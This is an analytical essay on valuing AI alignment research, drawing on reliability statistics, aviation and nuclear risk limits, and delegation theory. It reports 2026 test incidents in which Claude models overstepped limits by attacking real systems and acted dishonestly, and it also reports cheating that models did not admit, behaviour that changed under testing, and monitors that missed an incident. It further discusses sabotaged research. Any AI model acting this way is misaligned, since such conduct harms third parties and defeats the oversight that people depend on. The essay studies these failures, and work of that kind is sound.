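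A model can also misbehave seriously in ways its developer's audits missed. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks and biased in interpreting evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no sign that they had coordinated, pursued wider goals or tried to conceal what they did. The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

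The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in its own tests in July. Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct in the worst run "a severe form of dishonesty". According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the incident caused no real-world harm.

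Both organisations then replayed such situations in simulation to see whether other models would do the same. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for UK AISI. Six often attacked, even though they said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it also reasoned more often that someone might be testing its alignment.

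Researchers disagree about how much of this improvement is real. Anthropic thinks better training probably explains why biased reasoning has become rarer, and found in an experiment that extra alignment training reduced such reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness of being tested may explain part of the improvement in Opus 5.5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between the two organisations, though both explanations could be partly right.

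The disagreement matters because a model can attack less often in tests without attacking less often in real use. Suppose an old model never recognises tests and attacks in 80 per cent of them. A new model recognises five tests in eight and never attacks in those, but attacks in 80 per cent of the rest. Its overall rate in tests is only 30 per cent, but in real use it would attack as often as the old model.

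Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's replays, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have held back if they had thought the targets were real. But during the original incident, Mythos 5 had wrongly said that it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says the situation is simulated. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

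Newer models don't always do better. In tests by UK AISI, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued an attempt at sabotage 7 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Claude Opus 4.7. UK AISI also tested for cheating, in which a model reaches its goal by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model tested attempted to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Agentic misalignment had fallen almost to zero in Anthropic's tests by late 2025, but that improvement evidently did not extend to every other kind of failure.

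### Can partial progress make things worse?

Both the binary and graded conceptions assume that an unfinished agenda has, at worst, no value. But it could do harm if it hides failures that people would otherwise have noticed. Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw, and tests detect the flaw nine times out of ten. The chance that developers unknowingly release a flawed model is then 1 per cent. Now suppose a new training method halves the chance of the flaw to 5 per cent but makes it subtler, so that tests detect it only half the time. The chance of unknowingly releasing a flawed model rises to 2.5 per cent, even though models trained this way are less likely to have the flaw.

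Partial progress can also encourage developers to release a system earlier or trust it with more. If a method halves the failures per task and the developer then gives the model three times as many tasks, the total number of failures rises by half. The harm could grow further if the new tasks are more dangerous than the old ones. The extra work may still be worth having, but the claim that the method halves the risk leaves out the effect of the added tasks.

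Leike has some evidence against the worry about hidden failures. While developing Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that one set of training data was making the model much more aware of tests, and removed it. The model then became both less aware of tests and less misaligned. One would expect it to have behaved worse if it had been behaving well mostly because it recognised the tests. Leike concludes that test awareness played a fairly minor part in the improvements of 2025, although he can't say whether this holds for other developers' models. The question also remains open for the models of 2026, which recognise tests more often.

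Researchers can check whether a method removes a flaw or only hides it by training a model to have a known flaw, applying the method, and then looking for the flaw by every means they have. Hubinger recommends this, along with tools that read a model's internal activity. He reasons that a more capable model may be better at appearing aligned during a test, but will not clearly be better at keeping thoughts of deception out of its internal activity.

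Whether safety work brings release forward depends on why the developer hasn't released the model yet. If the developer would have released it on the same date regardless, perhaps because of competition, the work lowers the risk by its full effect. If the developer was waiting until the model seemed safe enough, the work lowers the risk per task but also leads to more tasks. In the example above, the method would still reduce total failures if the number of tasks less than doubled. A funder can make a net reduction in risk more likely by supporting work that helps developers recognize when not to release a model, as well as work that makes models look better.

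### When should credit be proportional?

An agenda deserves credit in proportion to the failures it prevents only if people can recover from those failures. When they can, total harm is roughly the sum of many separate harms, so preventing half of them prevents about half of the harm. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way to keep failures recoverable even if nobody can solve alignment. Developers would build safeguards that let them notice and correct a misaligned model, as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter.

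So far people have been able to recover from the failures of current models, but they haven't always noticed them quickly. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until August. It later scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. The seven-month delay mattered little because the model was only trying to finish an exercise, but a similar delay could matter a great deal if a more capable model were trying to gain power.

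The methods' failures also have to be independent, because methods that deal with the same mistakes add little to each other. For example, new training does little for users if it mostly removes mistakes that a monitor would have blocked anyway.

Anthropic's tests of its monitors showed how a model and its safeguard can fail together. The monitors that read the model's written reasoning after the event would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they too accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Other safeguards, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would have stopped it. A reader of Leike's essay argues that, in research done by AI, closely related models will tend to share subtle errors of judgement and so fail to correct each other. The same could happen in automated auditing if the auditor, the judge and the model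 under test come from one developer.

Copies of one model can also fail together. If 1,000 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and they fail independently, there will be about one failure a day, which people can study and repair. If one event can trigger a flaw they all share, there may be no failures for years and then 1,000 at once. The average number of failures is the same, but people may be unable to recover from 1,000 at once, and they get no warning from smaller failures.

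Finally, the measure of progress has to reflect what happens in real use. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. It has since added such a test, which will help with similar cases but not with situations nobody has thought of. Hubinger suggests testing models on records of real work inside AI companies, though he expects models will eventually learn to recognise even these as tests, because the records come from the past.

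Developers can also compare each model's audit scores with the failures that monitors later find in its ordinary work. If scores and failures fall together from one model to the next, a funder has good reason to judge the value of further training by its effect on the scores, at least for failures that monitors can recognise.

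## How reliable is reliable enough, and could it be shown?

On the threshold conception, research has value once a system is reliable enough, so someone has to decide how reliable is enough. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power set such thresholds decades ago, and people who worry about AI often use their figures.

### Where do the figures come from?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, tolerates a failure less often the more harm it would do. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), it gives these guidelines for the systems of large aircraft:

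| Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at roughly one per million flight hours, and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted such faults to cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so for convenience they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion flight hours. There have been no AI catastrophes,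 so nobody can derive a limit for them from past experience in this way.

The FAA doesn't rely on calculated probabilities alone. It generally rejects a design in which any single fault could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault. It also won't accept a calculated probability of 1 in a billion if experience suggests the failure can happen.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its safety goals on the other risks that people run. According to its history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the NRC decided in 1986 that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death, and no more than 0.1 per cent to their risk of dying from cancer. Its staff turned these goals into practical guidelines that each reactor should have a yearly chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 and a yearly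 chance of a large early release of radiation below 1 in 100,000.

The NRC doesn't license a plant on its safety goals alone, so even these are not simple pass marks. Its new rule for advanced reactors, Part 53, is looser still. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) explains that applicants propose their own risk measures and targets. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticizes the rule for never clearly defining "safe enough".

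### How far is AI from such limits?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, said in December 2025 that companies must make AI systems "millions of times safer". According to Transformer, he was comparing the risks from AI with those that people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors and asteroid strikes.

Russell gave a version of the arithmetic in an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. He takes 1 in 10 million per year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Extinction is worse, so he sets the acceptable chance of extinction at 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion, and concludes that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

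That conclusion implies a current risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year. The heads of AI companies have given higher figures, such as 10 per cent from Google's Sundar Pichai and 25 per cent from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but their figures are not annual, and they include catastrophes short of extinction. A risk of 10 per cent spread evenly over 20 years is about 1 in 200 per year, which is 500,000 to 5 million times Russell's limit.

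Russell starts from a much stricter limit than the NRC, whose guideline allows a chance of core damage 1,000 times higher. If we start from the NRC's figure and, like Russell, make extinction 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown, a risk of 1 in 1,000 is only 100 to 1,000 times too high. But a meltdown might kill thousands of people and extinction would kill billions, so one could argue that the limit for extinction should be far more than 100 times stricter. If the estimates of AI risk are roughly right, the comparison supports the claim that AI falls well short of nuclear standards, but it doesn't support any particular figure for how far short.

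Russell has asked AI companies for proof that they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to 1 in 100 million, according to Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. He also acknowledged to Handelsblatt, in *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), that safety is harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. In an interview with NDTV, he urged governments to set an acceptable risk for each type of consequence, as the FAA's table does.

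### What do companies and public rules require?

In the threshold conception, a model that crosses the threshold is safe enough to use. AI companies' safety policies contain many thresholds, but most are of a different kind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes risk thresholds, which state an unacceptable level of risk in numbers, from capability thresholds, which name abilities that could be dangerous without safeguards. A model that crosses a capability threshold, for example by becoming able to help a novice make a biological weapon, needs more safeguards.

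METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine developers' policies. Limits on risk itself are much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because their policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no method for measuring them.

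Anthropic's policy has moved away from an absolute limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and to pause development if it couldn't. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their AI systems won't commit sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the chance of a later catastrophe. It gives no maximum probability for such sabotage, and says that Anthropic can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

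The European Union's code of practice for AI is more demanding on paper. Companies that sign it must set clear, measurable thresholds for each systemic risk they identify and explain how these guide their decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). But the companies choose the thresholds themselves, so two of them could set very different limits and both comply with the code.

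### Should the limit be a number?

A numerical risk limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after spending billions on a model, that the remaining risk is acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends limits such as less than an X per cent chance of $Y million in damage per year. A developer can then work out how good its safeguards must be. If a model without safeguards had a 1 in 100 chance per year of causing some disaster, and the limit were 1 in 10,000, the safeguards would have to prevent 99 per cent of such disasters.

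The objection is that setting any limit means choosing what to give up. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed rejecting any reactor that would cause more than 10 delayed cancer deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people in generating the same amount. A reactor that caused 15 deaths would therefore have been rejected, even though the coal plant running in its place might have killed 200.

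Delaying the release of an AI system also delays its benefits. Suppose a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as one year of the system's benefits would be good, and releasing it now carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe. Each year of waiting forgoes one year of benefits. If each year of further research halves the risk, the first year prevents an expected loss equal to five years of benefits, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and the fourth only about 0.6. The developer should therefore release the system after three years, when the risk is 1 in 8,000. If a year of research cut the risk by only 5 per cent, the first year would prevent an expected loss equal to only half a year of benefits, so the developer should release the system immediately, at a risk of 1 in 1,000.

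The right limit therefore depends on how fast research lowers the risk and how bad a catastrophe would be. A planner who reasons this way uses the graded conception to choose the limit, but the threshold conception applies once a regulator enforces it.

Competition complicates the choice further. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Suppose a careful developer's system carries a 2 per cent risk, a rival's carries 5 per cent, and a limit of 1 per cent binds only the careful developer. If the rival releases its system only when the careful developer holds back, the limit raises the risk from 2 to 5 per cent. If the rival would release anyway, the limit lowers the combined risk from about 7 per cent to 5. Every developer can claim to be the careful one, so this is mainly an argument for a limit that binds them all. Whitworth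 reports that one chief executive told Russell privately that only governments could stop the race.

### From a yearly limit to a single task

Testers usually measure a system's failure rate per task, so to check a yearly limit they must convert it into a rate per task. If tasks fail independently, each with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of failure per task | At least one failure in 1,000 tasks | At least one failure in 1 million tasks |
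|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (99.9% reliable) | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Small chances add up for aircraft too. If all the aircraft of one type fly 100 million hours in total, a failure with a 1 in a billion chance per hour has about a 10 per cent chance of ever happening. If the type had 100 possible failures like this, all exactly at the limit, we should expect about ten accidents. The FAA stresses that its numbers are not targets for the accident rate, and reports that aircraft designed under the whole system of rules have had an acceptable record.

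An AI model can run as thousands of copies, which raises the reliability required on each task. If a regulator allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year and the copies together performed a billion tasks a year, the chance of catastrophe per task would have to stay below 1 in 10 trillion.

### How many tests would it take?

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, they need enough trials that a system with a failure rate of p would pass them all at most 5 per cent of the time:

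(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. To show that failures are rarer than 1 in a million, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total to support the same claim. If developers retrain the model because of the failure, they have a new system and, strictly, testing should start again.

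For the FAA's limit of 1 in a billion per hour, the rule requires 3 billion hours of flight. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to log that many. AI developers can run tests in parallel, so a large company could afford 3 million trials at a dollar each. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10 trillion would cost $30 trillion at a dollar per trial.

Two papers from 1993 argue that software engineers can't easily avoid this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered having separate teams write versions of the same program, so that one version can work when another fails. Suppose two versions each fail 1 time in 1,000, a claim that about 3,000 clean trials of each would support. If they fail independently, both will fail together only 1 time in a million. But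 independence is an assumption, and directly testing whether joint failures are that rare would take about 3 million trials. Butler and Finelli concluded that neither experiments nor general arguments could justify the assumption at such extreme levels of reliability. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of an AI training method and a monitor has the same difficulty justifying independence.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how well a record without failures predicts future reliability. If we start with almost no idea of a program's failure rate and it runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is roughly t/(t + s). A program that has run perfectly for a year thus has only about an even chance of running perfectly for another. For a 99.9 per cent chance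 of surviving the next 10 hours, it needs a record of about 10,000 hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini found that adding other evidence, such as good engineering practice, helped, but not enough to show that the most critical software was as reliable as it needed to be.

The FAA accepts that nobody can exhaustively test a complex aircraft system, so it also lets manufacturers support their case with a disciplined development process in which they check every requirement. Engineers also calculate the chance of rare failures from the failure rates of individual parts. The FAA warns that the parts may not fail independently, and asks for separate studies of anything that could disable several at once. Developers can't yet do this calculation for a neural network, because they don't know how to divide it into parts with known failure rates.

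### Can testers estimate failures they have never seen?

Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials needed. Testers choose inputs on which the model is likely to fail, then correct for how rarely those inputs occur in real use. Suppose a model can fail only on one kind of request, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of those it receives. To show that it fails on fewer than 1 in a million requests overall, testers need to show only that it fails on fewer than 1 in 100 of that kind, which takes about 300 trials without a failure instead of 3 million. This works only if testers know where the failures are, because a second, unknown kind of dangerous request would invalidate the result.

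In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested two ways to estimate how often small language models fail in rare cases. Importance sampling tests inputs that are likely to cause the failure more often, then corrects the estimate for that bias. The other method needs no example of the failure. It fits a statistical distribution to the scores a model gives its possible outputs and extends it to rarer events. Importance sampling did better, and both methods beat plain random testing. However, the experiments required an exact mathematical description of the inputs, which nobody has for the real world.

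In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that a model would produce a given bad response to each request, even if that probability was tiny. They found that the highest probability in a set of requests rises predictably as the set grows, which let them forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. At that ratio, 3,000 tests could support a forecast about 3 million uses, but only if real users send the same sort of requests as the testers and the pattern continues. A failure with a separate cause, such as a rare situation that changes the model's behaviour completely, might not fit the pattern.

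### When a trial doesn't count

The rule of three assumes that each trial is independent and resembles real use. Suppose testers run 3 million trials by making 10,000 small variations on each of 300 scenarios. If the model behaves the same way in every variation of a given scenario, the testers have learned about as much as they would from 300 trials, and can claim only that failures are rarer than 1 in 100.

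A model that recognises tests causes a worse problem. If it recognises 99 per cent of the 3 million trials and behaves well whenever it does, only the other 30,000 show how it behaves in real use. A perfect record then supports a limit of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times weaker than the testers think. If the model recognises every trial, the record supports no limit. Testers usually don't know what share it recognises, so they can't simply correct for it.

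MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that a central difference between AI and older industries is that an AI system could subvert its own assessment. An aircraft doesn't perform better because an inspector is watching. Anthropic likewise warns that its models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Its audits had already missed the severity of the misbehaviour in the 2026 incidents.

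More trials of the same kind won't fix this. Testers would learn more from trials the model can't distinguish from real work, or from a way to tell from its internal activity whether it has recognised a test. If either raised the share of informative trials from 1 to 10 per cent, it would help as much as running ten times as many trials.

### What is it worth to know?

People may not know that a system meets a limit, or may wrongly believe that it does. Anthropic (2026) faced a related difficulty when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 that February. It judged that the model had not crossed a capability threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage, rather than rely on the judgement alone.

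Evaluation research can be valuable even if it makes no system more reliable. Suppose a new system has an 80 per cent chance of meeting the limit, and releasing it brings a benefit of 1 if it does and a loss of 10 if it doesn't. Without a test, release has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so a careful developer withholds the system and gets nothing. Now suppose researchers develop a test that passes 95 per cent of systems that meet the limit and 10 per cent of those that don't. Releasing the system only if it passes has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.56.

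Alignment research that raises the chance of meeting the limit from 80 to 90 per cent has very different effects on different developers:

| Developer | Value at an 80% chance | Value at a 90% chance | Gain from the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, without the test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful, with the test | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Releases regardless | −1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

For the careful developer, the alignment research and the test are complements. Even a 90 per cent chance that the system is aligned is too low to justify release, so the research is worthless without the test. A developer who releases regardless benefits greatly from the research but gains nothing from the test. A funder who wants to support evaluations should therefore ask who would act on a bad result.

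The test also has to be accurate enough to be useful. If a system has an 80 per cent chance of meeting the limit, a test that passes more than 38 per cent of unsafe systems can't justify a release, and the careful developer will ignore it. Reducing that pass rate from 60 to 40 per cent therefore makes no difference. Below 38 per cent, each percentage point of reduction adds 0.02 to the value of the release decision. The rate rises again if unsafe systems can recognise tests and behave well during them.

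## How aligned must an AI be before work is handed over to it?

A developer can give an AI system some jobs and keep others, rather than releasing it for every purpose or withholding it altogether. People delegate to each other in the same way. They let financial advisers invest their savings, despite fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more about investing. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when it makes sense to give decisions to an AI system whose values differ from its user's.

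On one account, the answer depends on the system's accuracy, value alignment and reach. Accuracy is how closely its beliefs match the facts. Value alignment is how closely its aims match the user's. Reach is the range of decisions and options open to it, which may be wider than the user's. For instance, an AI that conducts thousands of negotiations at once will face decisions that no person would.

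### Could you trust it with any decision?

Suppose the user and the AI want the same things and differ only in their beliefs. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that the user should then be willing to hand over any decision whatever if, and only if, she totally trusts the AI. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the AI expects some quantity X to be at least t, she expects it to be at least t as well. In symbols, for every X and every t,

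U(X | A(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

where A(X) is the AI's expectation of X, and the left-hand side is the user's expectation of X once she learns that A(X) is at least t.

She can meet this condition without knowing beforehand what the AI believes. Suppose she thinks two theories are equally likely, and knows that the AI will be 80 per cent confident in the first if the first is true and 90 per cent confident in the second if the second is true. If she picks one theory herself and bets $1 on it at even odds, she expects to gain nothing. The AI would always pick the true theory, so she expects to gain $1 by letting it choose.

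Differences in values make the condition much harder to meet. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the user should be willing to hand over every decision only if the AI shares every preference between options that she would have once she knew exactly what it believed and wanted. The proof assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible decisions is rich enough to expose any disagreement.

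Suppose a financial adviser values each dollar of her own commission at ten cents of her client's money. One investment earns the client $100 and the adviser nothing, while another earns the client $95 and the adviser $60. The adviser scores them at 100 and 101 and picks the second, which costs the client $5. She may choose well in nearly every other case, but a client who would let her make any decision has to accept this one. The standard works like the binary conception, because an agent with one small flaw fails it just as a badly flawed agent does.

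### What if the job is limited?

An agent can fall well short of that standard and still be the right choice for a limited class of decisions. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, someone will offer the user a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent. The AI shares her values and will estimate the chance at either 60 or 40 per cent. She believes its estimates are far too cautious, so that rain is certain if the estimate is 60 and impossible if it is 40. She and the AI would each buy a ticket only if the price were below their own estimate.

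| Price of the ticket | If the user decides | If the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | Always buys, expects to gain 20 cents | Always buys, expected gain 20 cents |
| 50 cents | Expects to gain nothing | Buys only when it will rain, expected gain 25 cents |
| 90 cents | Never buys | Never buys |

At any price, the user does at least as well by letting the AI decide as by deciding alone, and she does better at prices between 40 and 60 cents. But the two still disagree. If the AI's estimate is 60 per cent and the ticket costs 90 cents, she would want to buy it, because she is sure it will pay $1, but the AI would refuse. She is no worse off than if she had decided alone, because without the AI's estimate she would have refused too.

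The user and the AI in this example differ only in their beliefs, but a difference in values can also be harmless if the job is limited. The financial adviser would serve her client perfectly if none of the investments on offer paid a commission.

A user often has to decide whether to hand work over to an AI before she knows which decisions will come up. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she score herself and the AI on the decisions each would probably face, and hand over the work if the AI scores better. They treat each decision as a gamble to accept or refuse. A chooser gains points for accepting a gamble that turns out well, and loses points for accepting one that turns out badly or refusing one that would have turned out well. Gambles count for more if they are larger or more likely to come up.

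An agent that can reach more options can do better simply because it comes across better gambles. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each comes across a box at random and decides whether to open it. Alice can reach three boxes, whose contents are worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. Bob can reach these and two more, worth 2.5 and 5. Both leave the −1.67 box closed, so Alice gains 0.67 on average and Bob gains 1.9. If Bob chose for Alice and kept a fee of 1, she would gain 0.9, which is still more than she gets by choosing for herself. Even an agent that always picked the worst of its options for her would be worth using if that option were better than her best.

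Giving an AI more access can also turn a minor flaw into a serious one. Suppose a person succeeds six times out of ten at a job worth $10, for an average of $6. An AI succeeds nine times out of ten but wastes $1 each time on computing it doesn't need, for an average of $8. It is misaligned but still the better choice. Now suppose the user also gives it access to her savings, and in one job out of 1,000 it finds a way to spend $10,000 of them on computing. That costs an average of $10 per job, which turns the $8 gain into a $2 loss. The AI is safe only in the narrower role, although its values are the same in both. A funder who holds the threshold conception therefore has to know what job the system will do before she can say how aligned it must be.

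These results assume that the user and the AI both choose whatever they judge to have the highest expected value. Real AI systems may not, since their preferences can change with context or even be circular. Herrmann and colleagues reply that if handing over every decision is hard to justify with such a consistent agent, it will be harder still with an opaque one. That is plausible but not proved, and a less consistent agent might sometimes be safer, for example if it stopped to ask before doing anything unusual.

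The scoring method also requires probabilities for the AI's beliefs, values and reach, which for a new system would be mostly guesses. It compares handing over only with deciding alone, although in the rain example the user would do even better by asking for the AI's estimate and then deciding for herself. In a longer version of the same paper, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) suggest that a user could learn which works better by trial and error, sometimes deciding and sometimes handing over. This led to the best policy in their early simulations, but they add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

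### Could AI do the alignment research?

Alignment research is one of the jobs that people could hand over to an AI. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike thinks people don't have to align a superintelligence directly. His easier goal is to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He argues that if people could have worked out how to align a superintelligence, this model could too.

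Leike thinks such a model is close. During 2025, Anthropic's models took over nearly all the coding for its alignment research and most of the transcript reading. Since Claude Sonnet 3.7, they have also passed the interview in which the alignment team asks candidates to come up with research ideas.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), calls an AI that is aligned enough to take over alignment research an alignment MVP, after the "minimum viable product" a company builds first. He argues that it can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could do the same research. It may be much easier to build, and it would work far faster than people. People could still check the research as the AI produced it and step in only when they found a problem.

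Under this plan, research can be valuable even if it would never work on a superintelligence. Suppose people working without AI help have a 10 per cent chance of aligning a superintelligence in time, and a 60 per cent chance of building a trustworthy AI researcher, which would then have a 40 per cent chance of finishing the job. The second route has a 24 per cent chance of success, and an agenda that raised the 60 per cent to 70 would add 4 percentage points. Nate Soares complains that much alignment research misses the hard part of the problem, but this plan would leave that part to the AI researcher.

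However, the 40 per cent could be far too high. Carlsmith warns that the problem may be too hard for any researcher of roughly human ability, and that developers may fail to build the AI or may give it too little time and computing power. The field is young and has few examples of good work for a model to learn from, and a capable model might deliberately do bad research to protect its own aims.

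### The basin of good deference

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, describes a plan for handing over far more than research. AI systems would do almost all the work of making their successors more capable and aligned, deal with outside dangers such as reckless rivals, and decide on strategy. People would keep control of long-term questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth.

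Greenblatt and Stastny don't think the first systems must be perfect. They hope to start in a "basin of good deference", with systems aligned, wise and competent enough to make each generation of successors better in all three respects without causing a catastrophe along the way. The idea builds on Paul Christiano's basin of corrigibility. A corrigible AI accepts correction and helps with it, so one that is corrigible enough would help people make it more so, much as a ball placed anywhere in a basin rolls to the bottom. Greenblatt and Stastny think corrigibility alone would not be enough, because a well-meaning AI could still make a disastrous strategic mistake.

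The first AIs given this work must not be scheming, that is, covertly pursuing aims of their own. They must also make a real effort at open-ended work that nobody can check, and show good judgement where feedback is poor, such as when deciding whether to make AI more capable or wait. They have to keep these qualities through the equivalent of decades of human work. Nobody knows how strong these qualities need to be, but Greenblatt and Stastny suggest aiming for the level of the best human experts in safety research. They guess that most of the difficulty is in getting AIs to match those experts safely for even a month, since such AIs might help to extend the period to decades.

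Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively estimate that, given a good start, the AIs have an over 90 per cent chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of only about a month over rivals. They assume that people have already dealt with scheming, which they consider a large part of the difficulty. If people have a 30 per cent chance of achieving a good start, the overall chance of success is about 27 per cent.

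They are not certain that the basin exists, though they feel "pretty confident that something like this is real". They say it is unclear how it works or how easy it is to reach. If it doesn't exist, people could still hand over other work, but not the work of making later AIs fit to take over. They think it more likely that the basin exists but is very hard to reach.

### How much does the starting point matter?

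A toy model shows how a small difference at the start could decide the outcome. Let q be the quality of a generation of AI systems, from 0 to 1, combining its alignment, wisdom and competence. Suppose that from one generation to the next, quality moves away from 0.8 by half its current distance, until it reaches 0 or 1:

next q = 0.8 + 1.5 × (q − 0.8)

The 0.8 and the 1.5 are invented for illustration.

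| Generation | Starting quality 0.82 | Starting quality 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Third | 0.845 | 0.755 |
| Fifth | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Seventh | 1 | 0.57 |
| Ninth | 1 | 0.29 |
| Eleventh | 1 | 0 |

An agenda that raises the starting quality from 0.78 to 0.82 turns failure into success, but one that raises it from 0.60 to 0.64 achieves nothing, because quality reaches 0 by the fifth generation from either start. The model therefore fits the threshold conception, with the threshold at the edge of the basin. Since nobody knows where that edge is, the expected value of progress is still graded, as it is for other thresholds whose location is unknown.

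Quality above the threshold is also useful, because progress is likely to be uneven. Suppose the second generation is 0.04 worse than the formula predicts. A start at 0.82 then leads to 0.79 and a steady decline, while a start at 0.90 leads to 0.91 and continued improvement. Under a strict threshold conception, raising the start from 0.82 to 0.90 would not count as greater success.

Human help can lower the edge. At 0.76, quality would fall by 0.02 in the next generation, so human reviewers who add 0.02 each generation exactly offset the decline. Any start above 0.76, such as 0.78, then leads upwards. If undetected errors instead take away 0.02 each generation, the edge rises to 0.84, and a start at 0.82 leads downwards. Greenblatt and Stastny expect people to help at first, perhaps by making strategic choices until the AIs can, though they think human work would soon become too slow to compete.

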